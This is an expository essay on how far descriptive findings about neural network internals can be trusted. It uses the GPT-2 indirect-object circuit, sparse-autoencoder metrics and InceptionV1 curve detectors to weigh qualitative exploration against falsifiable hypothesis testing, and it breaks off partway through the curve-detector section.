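# The scientific validity of descriptive findings about neural network internals

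## What a descriptive finding is and what it can claim

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called *weights*, which then stay fixed. The network combines each input with the weights layer by layer, producing intermediate numbers called *activations*. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out every weight and activation, but the printout explains very little. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts and their interactions.

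Researchers in this field often report *descriptive findings*, which describe what is inside a network, or what a part of it does, based on observation rather than a test of a hypothesis stated beforehand. For example, they may find a unit in a vision network that responds to curves, or a group of components in a language model that copies names.

The scientific value of descriptive findings is still an open question. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that mechanistic interpretability "remains largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on mathematical laws. They argue that functions with a meaning in human terms, such as telling dogs from cats by their pixels, are hard to express mathematically, and they credit the field with finding phenomena that theorists then set out to explain. But they also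 note that its researchers share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". A reader of the sentence "this part of the model does X" therefore has to work out how strong the claim is before asking whether it is true.

### Parts and tools

A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer, with one activation for a given input. Early work found some neurons that matched human concepts, but a network may also spread a representation over many neurons (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*). Researchers therefore speak of *features*, which are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in its activations. To find candidate features, they often train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary.

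*Transformer* language models such as GPT-2 work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model keeps a list of numbers at each token's position, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. *Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. A head compares a *query* computed at the current position with a *key* computed at each position so far. The better the match, the more *attention* that position gets, and the more of its *value* the head copies. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called its *logit*, and a higher logit means a more probable token. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a particular computation.

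A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. It leaves the network unchanged. In an *intervention*, the researcher changes part of the network's computation and checks how this affects later parts of the network or its output. *Ablation* removes a part by setting its output to zero or to an average, and *patching* replaces a part's activations with those from a different input.

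### Descriptive, qualitative, mechanistic

People often confuse the terms "descriptive", "qualitative" and "mechanistic", which refer to a study's method, evidence and subject, respectively. In descriptive work, researchers observe without stating a hypothesis beforehand. In qualitative work, the evidence is a pattern that someone inspects and interprets rather than a number compared with a threshold. Mechanistic work examines how the network gets from input to output.

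Suppose a researcher trains a probe on every layer of a chatbot and reports how accurately each one predicts that the chatbot will refuse a request. This finding is descriptive and entirely numerical, and it doesn't show whether the network uses the information at all. Suppose a colleague predicts that silencing certain heads will shift another head's attention from one name to a second name, and then compares two attention maps by eye. This evidence is qualitative, but it tests a hypothesis that could have failed. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did mechanistic work that was neither descriptive nor qualitative. They took a published circuit, worked out which sentences its stated algorithm should fail on, and measured what happened.

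"Mechanistic" causes the most trouble of the three. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses. The narrow technical use requires a causal claim, and the broad technical use admits any exploration of a model's internals. Of the two cultural uses, one refers to a particular movement and the other to all interpretability research. A strict definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, restated in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), requires an explanation to concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, yield testable predictions and trace a continuous causal chain. A probing result alone does not meet that definition. Yet according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers now often class probing as a mechanistic method, although probing is older than mechanistic interpretability, so the word in a paper's title does not reliably indicate what kind of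 evidence the paper contains.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification* (IOI). The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean gap between the two logits was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Most of what follows uses this *logit difference* as its measure.

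One simple way to do the task is to find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads implement this procedure. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they call *path patching*. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but, along one chosen route, replaced a single head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, then measured how much the logit difference changed. The heads with the largest direct effect on the output formed the first groups. Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that fed into those, and so on back towards the input.

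| Group | Heads | Claimed role in the sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name repeats |
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copied information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-Inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John" and turn the Name Movers' attention away from that name |
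| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names and push the output the other way, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Mostly copy names, and matter chiefly once a researcher has removed the Name Movers |

Other researchers have retested this early result ever since. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes IOI as the most replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature and uses the head groups as an answer key for six search algorithms. Agreement with the key would show that an algorithm recovers the same heads, but not that the groups' names accurately describe what those heads do.

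### Five claims in one report

"Head 9.9 is a Name Mover" (layer 9, head 9) looks like one statement. A report built around it may contain five, here in rising order of strength:

1. A pattern exists in the activations or weights.
2. A unit can be given a label that says what it responds to or does.
3. The unit plays a causal role in the output.
4. Several units together form a mechanism.
5. The result holds for other inputs and other models.

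*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ordering, taken from the theory of causation. Its levels are association, intervention and counterfactual (what would have happened on the same input), and evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. If activations at a layer correlate with refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the researcher can claim that effect for the conditions tested, but cannot claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues find that papers often describe evidence of association in the language of the higher levels.

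The five claims are only roughly in order. A causal result can come before a label, as when Wang and colleagues knew that certain heads mattered before they had names for them. Any of the other claims can also be general. For example, a pattern might recur in every model without having an effect in any of them.

At the end of the sentence, the Name Movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and the S-Inhibition heads put 0.51 of theirs on the second mention of the subject. Anyone can download the model and check these attention patterns, which makes this about the safest claim in the paper. It is also a limited claim, because the Negative Name Movers attend to names in the same way as the Name Movers but have the opposite effect on the output, so you couldn't distinguish the two groups from the attention map alone.

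The label "Name Mover" implies that the head copies whichever name it attends to. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the model's internal state at a name, passed it through the head's output weights, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens that came out. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for all three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of the circuit, distinguishes "head 9.9 is in the circuit" from the stronger claim "head 9.9 is a name-mover" and judges that the weights support the stronger claim.

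Other labels fit less well. Earlier work defined an induction head as one that detects that a token has occurred before and predicts that the token that followed it last time will follow again. Two of the circuit's four Induction heads do this on random repeated text. In the IOI sentences, though, the heads' output points to the *position* of the first "John", and the authors say they did not investigate how. The label is correct for those two heads, but it describes a different function from the one they perform in the IOI sentences.

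**Causal role.** Patching the direct route from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the output causes a large drop in the logit difference, so these heads matter. What they contribute is a further question, which Hu and colleagues mark as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. The work on the S-Inhibition heads shows what it takes to get from one to the other. These heads might pass on *which name* to avoid or *which position* to avoid. Wang and colleagues built altered sentences in which one signal stayed correct while the other was wrong, and patched the heads' outputs from those sentences into normal runs. The results fit a simple sum:

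logit difference ≈ 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*

Each variable is 1 when its signal is intact and −1 when it is inverted, and *name* is 0 when the name is an unrelated one. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. With both signals inverted, the measured logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit. Position has more than twice the effect of the name itself, which could not have been learned just by finding that the heads matter.

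Ablation can also mislead in the other direction, because removing a part that contributes a lot in normal operation may have little effect. Removing all three Name Movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This unexpected result led to the discovery of those heads, the Backup Name Movers.

**Mechanism.** This claim covers the heads jointly and the connections between them. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, the 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference, though this figure varies with the method of ablation. They showed that this result doesn't prove the account is complete, because a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came about as close to the model's score. They therefore also tested whether the circuit and the model stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. The two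 stayed similar for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a targeted search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. The account also covers only attention heads, and the model cannot do the task without the *MLPs*, the layers between them.

Later checks have had mixed results. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) re-examined the connections and found that the S-Inhibition heads were the strongest input to the Name Movers' queries but only the tenth strongest input to their keys. Both results closely match the original description. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied three deliberately strict statistical tests to the circuit. The circuit failed all three, but it was still significantly more faithful to the model than random subnetworks 90% of the model's size.

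**Generality.** The stated algorithm drops every name that occurs twice, so it should fail when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues had tested the whole model on such sentences, and it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. Nainani and colleagues also tested the isolated circuit. When they inserted "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, the model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, while the circuit alone scored 2.72. With a third "Mary", the model scored 1.23 and the circuit 3.17. The circuit should not outperform the model it explains, and they traced the fault to the ablation. It had disconnected the duplicate-detecting heads from every position except the second "John", which gave the circuit the name to suppress. When they searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the original heads again, with some added connections. The list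 of heads therefore generalized to the new sentences better than the three-step algorithm did.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduced the circuit in a larger model, GPT-2 medium. (Mechanistic Validity mistakenly lists this as untested.) The negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name and makes the model less likely to predict it, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names. Merullo and colleagues then gave the model a task with no people in it, naming the colour of one object in a list. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same as in the original task. They take this as evidence that at least part of the circuit belongs to a more general mechanism for choosing among alternatives in the text. If they are right, the finding holds more widely than its discoverers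 had shown, and "indirect object" is too narrow a name for what some of these heads do.

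## Whether description should come before hypothesis testing

Nobody predicted the Backup Name Movers, the attention heads that take over when the Name Movers are removed. If Wang and colleagues had only wanted to test a prior hypothesis, they could have stopped after reporting that removing the Name Movers had little effect.

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), argue that a young field needs a lot of exploratory work, and that much of it should be qualitative. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

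1. In a new field, researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to consider.
2. A single number computed from rich data leaves out most of what the data contain.
3. A metric is only as good as its link to the property of interest, and in a new field nobody has established those links.
4. Qualitative evidence should therefore guide the research, and researchers should keep returning to it to check their metrics.

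Olah and Jermyn expect good metrics to grow out of qualitative work, but they concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with that work. Their main safeguard is the *signal of structure*, a pattern too complex to come from noise or from the measuring method. They also suggest that researchers like summary statistics partly for social reasons, because line plots, which need one number per point, are understood in every field and protect researchers from being accused of not doing science.

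### Which hypotheses to consider

A test between two hypotheses is useful when one of them is probably right. Olah and Jermyn give the example of a gravitational-wave experiment that compares general relativity with a rival theory. Physicists know what each theory predicts, so they can look for a quantity on which the predictions differ. But a physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and no test among the listed candidates could have corrected the omission.

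Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is closer to the second case because even its basic concepts are in doubt. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic publishes its work, leaves open whether features are really in the model or are "just a pragmatically useful abstraction".

A small experiment from outside the field suggests that having a hypothesis can also stop people from noticing things. For *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020), Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. A plot of the two variables shows a gorilla. One group of students had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differ in their average number of steps. The other group only had to report what they concluded from the data. The follow-up article, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, reports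 that students in this second group were almost five times as likely to notice the gorilla.

Critics replied in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that spotting an irrelevant picture has little in common with making a discovery, and pointed out that Yanai and Lercher had reached their conclusion by testing a hypothesis. Also, because both groups received data with a gorilla in it, the experiment measured how often people miss a pattern that is there, but not how often they see one that isn't. Yanai and Lercher themselves say that free exploration leads to many false ideas and blind alleys.

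### Whether the field is pre-paradigmatic

The first premise depends on Olah and Jermyn's view that interpretability is *pre-paradigmatic*, philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's term for a field that does not yet share basic concepts, methods and standards. Lee Sharkey disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), arguing that the field took almost all of these from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition of studying networks of simple units. Researchers in those fields already held that networks represent things, that one representation can spread over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap. By 1959, neuroscientists were also looking for the inputs that most excite a neuron. They have also used a form of ablation, burning or cooling part of a brain.

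If Sharkey is right, researchers had more hypotheses available than the first premise suggests. His best example is the *polysemantic* neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. These neurons caused a crisis for early interpretability researchers, who had hoped to explain networks one neuron at a time. Neuroscientists had been describing such neurons, under the name "mixed selectivity", since perhaps 1998.

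The disagreement matters less in practice than Sharkey's title suggests. He calls his post "vague and handwavy" and accepts that the field could count as pre-paradigmatic if you see it as a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience. He also believes that the current approach, built on sparse autoencoders, is itself in crisis, partly because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Borrowed concepts give researchers hypotheses to test, but those hypotheses may not include the right one.

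In Sharkey's history, some deep learning researchers doubted between about 2012 and 2021 that networks contained any interpretable structure, so simply documenting some was a contribution. That doubt has largely gone, so a bare description of one more example is now worth less.

A field that doesn't know which hypotheses to consider may also lack the right words for what it sees, which is a difficulty for the description-first view. The blog post *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* cites Kuhn's opinion that research without a paradigm amounts to gathering facts more or less at random. It imagines an observer who finds a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer, and also when two different gases mix, and who concludes that it "must be polysemantic". The quantity behaves like entropy, a single property for which the observer has no concept. The description is wrong even though the observations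 are correct, and more observations of the same kind wouldn't necessarily correct it.

### What a single number leaves out

Olah and Jermyn support their second premise with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. He wanted to counter the belief that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough", as Scientific American quotes him. Each dataset has 11 pairs of values, *x* and *y*. The four look very different when plotted, but their summary statistics are nearly identical. In each, *x* has a mean of 9 and a variance of 11, *y* has a mean of 7.50 and a variance of about 4.125, the correlation is about 0.816, and the best-fitting line is *y* = 3.00 + 0.500*x*.

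| Dataset | What the plot shows | What the fitted line gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| I | Points scattered around a rising line | Very little |
| II | A smooth curve that peaks near *x* = 11 and then falls | It keeps rising where the data fall |
| III | Ten points on a line with a slope of about 0.35, and one point far above it at (13, 12.74) | The one outlier makes the slope too steep, and lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.816 |
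| IV | Ten points at *x* = 8, and one at (19, 12.50) | The one distant point produces the whole correlation |

Someone who saw only the summary statistics would treat all four datasets as the same noisy linear trend, which fairly describes only one of them. However, the quartet shows only that these particular statistics are inadequate. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, lists others that do differ between the datasets, including a runs test, which checks whether long stretches of points fall on the same side of the line, and a test of whether the distances from the line follow a normal distribution. An analyst has to think of running these tests, but the problem is immediately visible in a plot.

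Plotting also works unusually well in this example because all 11 pairs of numbers fit on one plot. GPT-2 small has more than 36,000 neurons in its MLP layers alone, each with an activation for every token. To plot them, a researcher has to choose some neurons, some texts and a layout, so the picture is also a summary and can leave out the part that matters too.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives an example in which visual intuition fails. Most random points drawn from a normal distribution in one dimension fall near the centre. In high dimensions, nearly all the points lie in a thin shell at about the same distance from the centre, although people expect them to fall near it as they do in one dimension. This happens even though the probability density is still highest at the centre. For *d* independent dimensions with variance 1, the distance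 is about √*d*. In 10,000 dimensions it is about 100, and almost every point lies at a distance between 98 and 102.

Researchers often describe a neuron by using a tool to search for its ideal input, but the result can be misleading. For a neuron that responds to images of random noise, the tool may produce a plain grey square, even though the images that activate the neuron most strongly look like television static. Anyone who labelled the neuron from the grey square alone would get it wrong.

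### Whether a metric tracks the property of interest

The third premise concerns *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure tracks the property it is said to measure. Olah and Jermyn describe papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it very carefully. They call this "Cargo-Cult Science", the physicist Richard Feynman's name for work that only looks rigorous. Error bars show only how precisely a metric was measured, so they can't establish that it tracks the property.

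*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) shows how this question arises even for a sensible measure. The researchers trained language models on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. To assess each model's interpretability, they pruned it to the small circuit it uses for a given task and measured the circuit's size. Size is a reasonable stand-in for interpretability because a smaller circuit gives a reader less to work through. But a person may still fail to understand a small circuit, and measuring its size won't detect this.

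Olah and Jermyn's own example of a misleading metric comes from work on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes. To keep the number of active features low, researchers usually train an SAE with an *L1 penalty*, which grows in proportion to each feature's activation. This has a side effect called *shrinkage*. Lowering any activation lowers the penalty, so the features come out weaker than they should. Jermyn and three colleagues tried a different penalty:

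penalty = (*A*/*B*) × tanh(*B* × activation)

The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off. For a weak activation the slope is about *A*, so the penalty pushes the activation towards zero just as L1 would. For a strong activation the slope is almost zero, so the penalty barely shrinks it.

The team judged the result by two standard statistics. *L0* is the average number of features active at once, and *loss recovered* is the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The tanh penalty gave a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin. The researchers then looked at the features themselves and found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that were active too often, in the worst cases more than 10% of the time. Varying *A* and *B* over a wide range didn't help,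 nor did several changes to the SAE's design, so they put the method aside. They couldn't fully explain the failure. Under their simplest theory, a stronger penalty should have removed the overactive features, but it didn't.

This is good evidence for the third premise, because both metrics improved while the property the researchers cared about got worse. But the case also supports people who would replace a bad metric with a better one. The team had to inspect features to find the problem, but once they knew what was wrong, they could measure it by how often each feature is active. A computer can track that frequency and catch the same problem again without anyone inspecting the features.

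The evidence is also limited because the update gives no score for how hard the features were to interpret, and the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The verdict on tanh also turned out to apply to one setup. A newer training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses a tanh penalty again, along with a learned threshold below which a feature's activation becomes zero and a small penalty on features that don't fire. The team had not extensively tested each choice separately, so it is unclear which change made the tanh penalty usable.

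Anthropic's researchers have continued to combine quantitative measures with inspection. In another note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, they recommend using the SAE's training loss to choose settings, but warn that the loss is only imperfectly related to how useful the features are and that this relationship may not hold at larger scales.

### The demand for a claim that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos make the strongest case against relying on description. They want researchers to make *falsifiable* claims and to say in advance what observation would show those claims to be wrong. A visualisation alone is not a falsifiable claim. It can make readers feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not it is accurate, and Leavitt and Morcos advise more scepticism the more intuitive a picture feels. Olah and Jermyn, by contrast, count a sufficiently striking pattern as evidence.

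Leavitt and Morcos show what they mean with four versions of a hypothesis about *feature-selective* neurons, which respond mainly to one feature:

- **Very weak:** These neurons are the foundation of how the network functions. No observation could contradict this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
- **Weak:** If selectivity matters, such neurons should exist. The prediction could fail, but its success proves little. Some selective neurons might arise by chance, and others might exist without mattering.
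- **Average:** If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating these neurons should lower accuracy.
- **Strong:** Ablating curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, ablating such a direction should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

Many descriptive findings would support only the weak version, since they establish that something exists. Leavitt and Morcos argue that people have already mistaken the existence of something in a network for evidence that the network uses it. One well-known study found that the activity of a single neuron in a language model, the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a text was favourable. When other researchers later ablated it, the model could still detect sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos themselves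 trained networks with a penalty on neurons that were selective for particular classes of input. Reducing this selectivity did little harm to the networks' performance and sometimes improved it.

The ablation evidence was more mixed. In one study of language models, removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. But even if selectivity is sometimes useful, researchers could not have learned how useful it is just by observing that selective neurons exist.

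*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining machine learning models. A third left their explanations untested, offering only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Of all the papers, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested the explanations on people. The share with only anecdotes fell over the period. These figures cover explainable AI in general, where the most common kind of explanation scores the importance of each input feature, so they don't directly measure the practices of researchers who study circuits.

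Quantitative evaluations did not always test the right thing either. In 73 of the papers, the researchers measured exactly one property, often *coherence*, which means agreement with background knowledge and beliefs. But when a model has learned something nonsensical, an accurate explanation of it will look wrong. An explanation can therefore score well on coherence because it is plausible, even if it is incorrect. Olah and Jermyn complain about this kind of mismatch.

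More recent papers look somewhat better. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about each paper, and agreed with 88% of its answers in a sample of 25. By this count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, which is the match between an explanation and what the model does. Only 11% included a user study, and the same share formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. The two surveys used different questions, so comparing the 56% with Nauta and colleagues' 58% can't show whether practice improved, though faithfulness is more relevant to test than coherence.

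Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that explainability research has worked in the wrong order, by developing methods before deciding what counts as a good explanation. They argue that deep learning could succeed with methods first and theory later because benchmark scores showed when a method was working, and that explainability has no comparable signal of progress. This argument seriously challenges the hope that standards will emerge from practice. It applies only partly to Olah and Jermyn, because Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on model internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding.

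Interventions have done the most to make claims about internals testable, because a researcher can predict what a change will do and then be wrong. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that causal and mechanistic studies come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than earlier work did, with hypotheses that are "weakly to moderately falsifiable". But they point out that changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and that the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Different features can also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the true cause.

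Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step" and accept that a visualisation may simply suggest a hypothesis to test by other means. So both sides would let a researcher explore first, but they disagree about what the resulting description is worth before anyone has tested it. Olah and Jermyn think it can be a finding in its own right, while Leavitt and Morcos treat it as a reason to run an experiment. The two sides' examples support Leavitt and Morcos on claims about function. A claim that a pattern exists doesn't need an ablation, but it does need some reason to trust the person who saw the pattern.

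### How often looking goes wrong

Inspecting units is a form of measurement, so it has an error rate. Suppose a researcher inspects 1,000 units, 300 of which have one clear meaning. She recognises 90% of these, which gives 270 correct labels, but she also sees a meaning in 20% of the other 700, which gives 140 incorrect labels. In this invented example, she judges 83% of the units correctly, but about a third of the labels she reports are wrong. Reports based on inspection rarely give these rates, so readers usually can't calculate what share of the labels are wrong.

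Leavitt and Morcos list several reasons to expect false alarms. A researcher may unintentionally pick the most convincing examples. An ambiguous picture can work like a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe. The researcher also makes many small choices, such as which data to include and what to compare, and each is another chance to produce an attractive result. Inspection is also too slow to repeat for every model, dataset and setting that might matter.

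Their main example is the *saliency map*, a heatmap meant to show which parts of an image led a network to its decision. The maps looked convincing, but a simple correlation showed that many of them barely changed after researchers randomised the network's weights. In the tanh case, people were misled by the numbers and found the mistake by inspection. Here the reverse happened, so neither kind of evidence can always serve as the check on the other.

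An unknown error rate can matter less for a comparison than for an absolute claim. The tanh result compared two sets of features. If the inspectors were too ready to see meaning, they probably were for both sets, and the difference between the sets could remain. The same bias would inflate the count behind an absolute claim such as "most of these features are interpretable". Even a comparison is more reliable if the inspectors don't know which set they are looking at. Several people can also label the same features independently and report how often they agree. This makes inspection quantitative while still using human judgement, although people who share a bias may agree and all be wrong.

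### Exploring on one set of data and confirming on another

As a compromise, a researcher can explore one set of texts freely, write down a prediction, and test it on texts that nobody has looked at. This keeps the freedom that Olah and Jermyn want at the start and produces the falsifiable claim that Leavitt and Morcos ask for. The test is also easy to run, because researchers can give a network as many new inputs as they like. A pattern that appeared by chance, or because someone chose favorable examples, will probably disappear in the second set.

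A second set of data drawn in the same way as the first will contain the same coincidences. Lee and colleagues give a simplified example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose a grammatical gender for the doctor. Imagine that every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model bases gender on profession, or it might detect men, which would mean the model has no such bias. Every new sentence from the same data will fit both descriptions. To tell them apart, the researcher needs a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

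Similarly, new sentences from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates would have kept confirming the indirect-object circuit's three-step algorithm, whatever names and places they used. Nainani and colleagues could choose a more revealing test, adding an extra "Mary", because they had a specific failure in mind. To confirm a description, researchers therefore need data on which it might fail, and finding such data requires a rival hypothesis, which, according to the first premise, a new field lacks.

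The same problem can arise when a finding from one kind of text is applied to another. Lee and colleagues cite a feature associated with refusing requests, which researchers had identified from a model's activations on chats. The feature failed to generalise when the researchers gave the model ordinary web text. Testing it on a second set of chats might well have confirmed it.

Splitting the data also doesn't fix a faulty metric. The tanh penalty would probably have scored just as well on new text, because its good scores came from measuring something other than interpretability, not from chance. Similarly, a tool that introduces a pattern of its own, as the saliency methods did, will introduce it in both halves of the data.

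Sometimes researchers can't run the confirming test with the available tools. Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether networks need to learn class selectivity. Ablating a neuron couldn't show this, because the rest of the network had developed with that neuron present. More held-out data wouldn't have helped either. They had to invent a new training penalty and train different networks with it.

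## When visible structure rules out chance and artifact

Even the simple claim that a pattern exists needs some protection against researchers seeing what they hope to see. Olah and Jermyn look for it in the pattern itself. They define the *signal of structure* as any structure in a qualitative observation that "cannot be an artifact of measurement or have come from another source", and so must reflect something in the object studied, whether or not anyone understands it yet.

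Olah and Jermyn describe this as an informal, "unsupervised" version of statistical significance. A significance test compares a hypothesis, ideally registered in advance, with a null hypothesis. In the informal version, the researcher starts with a pattern that nobody predicted and rejects the idea that it is noise or an artifact. Nobody calculates a probability, because they expect the pattern to be complex enough to pass any reasonable significance threshold by orders of magnitude.

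### An argument by elimination

The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The pattern is too complex to be noise.
2. Nothing except the network could have produced it.
3. Therefore, the pattern reflects some structure in the network.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The premise about chance is easier to check, because a researcher with a model of the noise can estimate how often chance would produce such a pattern. The premise about artifacts covers every other possible source, including the input data, the method and the observer. A researcher can only rule out the sources she thinks of. This is a difficulty for Olah and Jermyn, who argue for exploratory work because people in a new field easily overlook the right hypothesis. Those people could also overlook a source of artifacts.

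Olah and Jermyn give the example of DeepDream, a program that repeatedly adjusts an image to strengthen the activations in part of a vision network, until eyes and animal faces appear all over it. They argue that these images are too complex to be noise and that their structure could only have come from the network. However, some of the structure comes from the starting image if that is a photograph, and researchers also add constraints that make such images look more natural. Still, a constraint that favours smooth shapes doesn't contain a dog's face, so the network must have contributed something.

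Olah and Jermyn also look for signs of good qualitative work such as a principled understanding of what you are seeing and why it makes sense to look at it. A magnifying glass just makes things bigger, so it's clear how the image relates to the object. Similarly, a network computes with its weights, so a plot of the weights shows part of the computation directly. It's less clear how a picture produced by a long calculation relates to the network, and every step of the calculation could introduce artifacts.

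### Selection and chance finds

Researchers usually publish their most striking examples. Olah and Jermyn claim that a strong enough pattern remains convincing even if someone cherry-picked it, and simple arithmetic supports them:

expected chance finds = number of units inspected × probability of the pattern in one unit

Suppose a researcher looks through 10,000 five-by-five grids of weights and publishes only one, in which the middle row is all positive and every other weight is negative. If the sign of each weight were an independent coin toss, the probability of this pattern would be 1/2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million, and the expected number of such grids among the 10,000 would be 0.0003. Some other patterns would probably have impressed her just as much, but even if there were 100 of them, the expected number would only rise to 0.03. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the stripe,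 even though she selected it from 10,000 grids.

A weaker pattern would not be convincing after the same selection. If only ten particular signs had to match, the probability would be 1 in 1,024, and she could expect to find about ten such grids by chance. Readers would then need to know how many grids she inspected.

The calculation for the stripe also assumes that the 25 signs are independent. Suppose the plotting software smooths each row so that its five weights always share a sign. Five coin tosses now decide the whole grid, so the probability of the stripe is 1 in 32, and the researcher can expect about 310 stripes by chance. The picture looks as complex as before, and someone judging it by eye can't tell how many of the details that fit the pattern are independent.

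Dependence between grids leaves the expected number of chance finds unchanged but can make them cluster, so ten similar grids from one network may be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

Olah and Jermyn think interpretability still has many glaring patterns left to find, whereas researchers in mature fields have generally found theirs. If Olah and Jermyn are right, their argument will become less useful as interpretability develops, because more of the remaining patterns will be weak enough for selection to matter.

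### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The argument works well for a group of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in an early layer, mixed3b, that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation.

InceptionV1 is a *convolutional* network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. The connection between one of these neurons and a neuron in the previous layer is a 5 × 5 grid. Activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one at positions where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative. Olah and colleagues plotted the grids that connect simpler curve detectors to the ones in mixed3b. When the two neurons had similar orientations, the positive weights formed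 a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. When the orientations were opposed, the weights along the curve were negative. The pattern rotated with the orientation of the later neuron.

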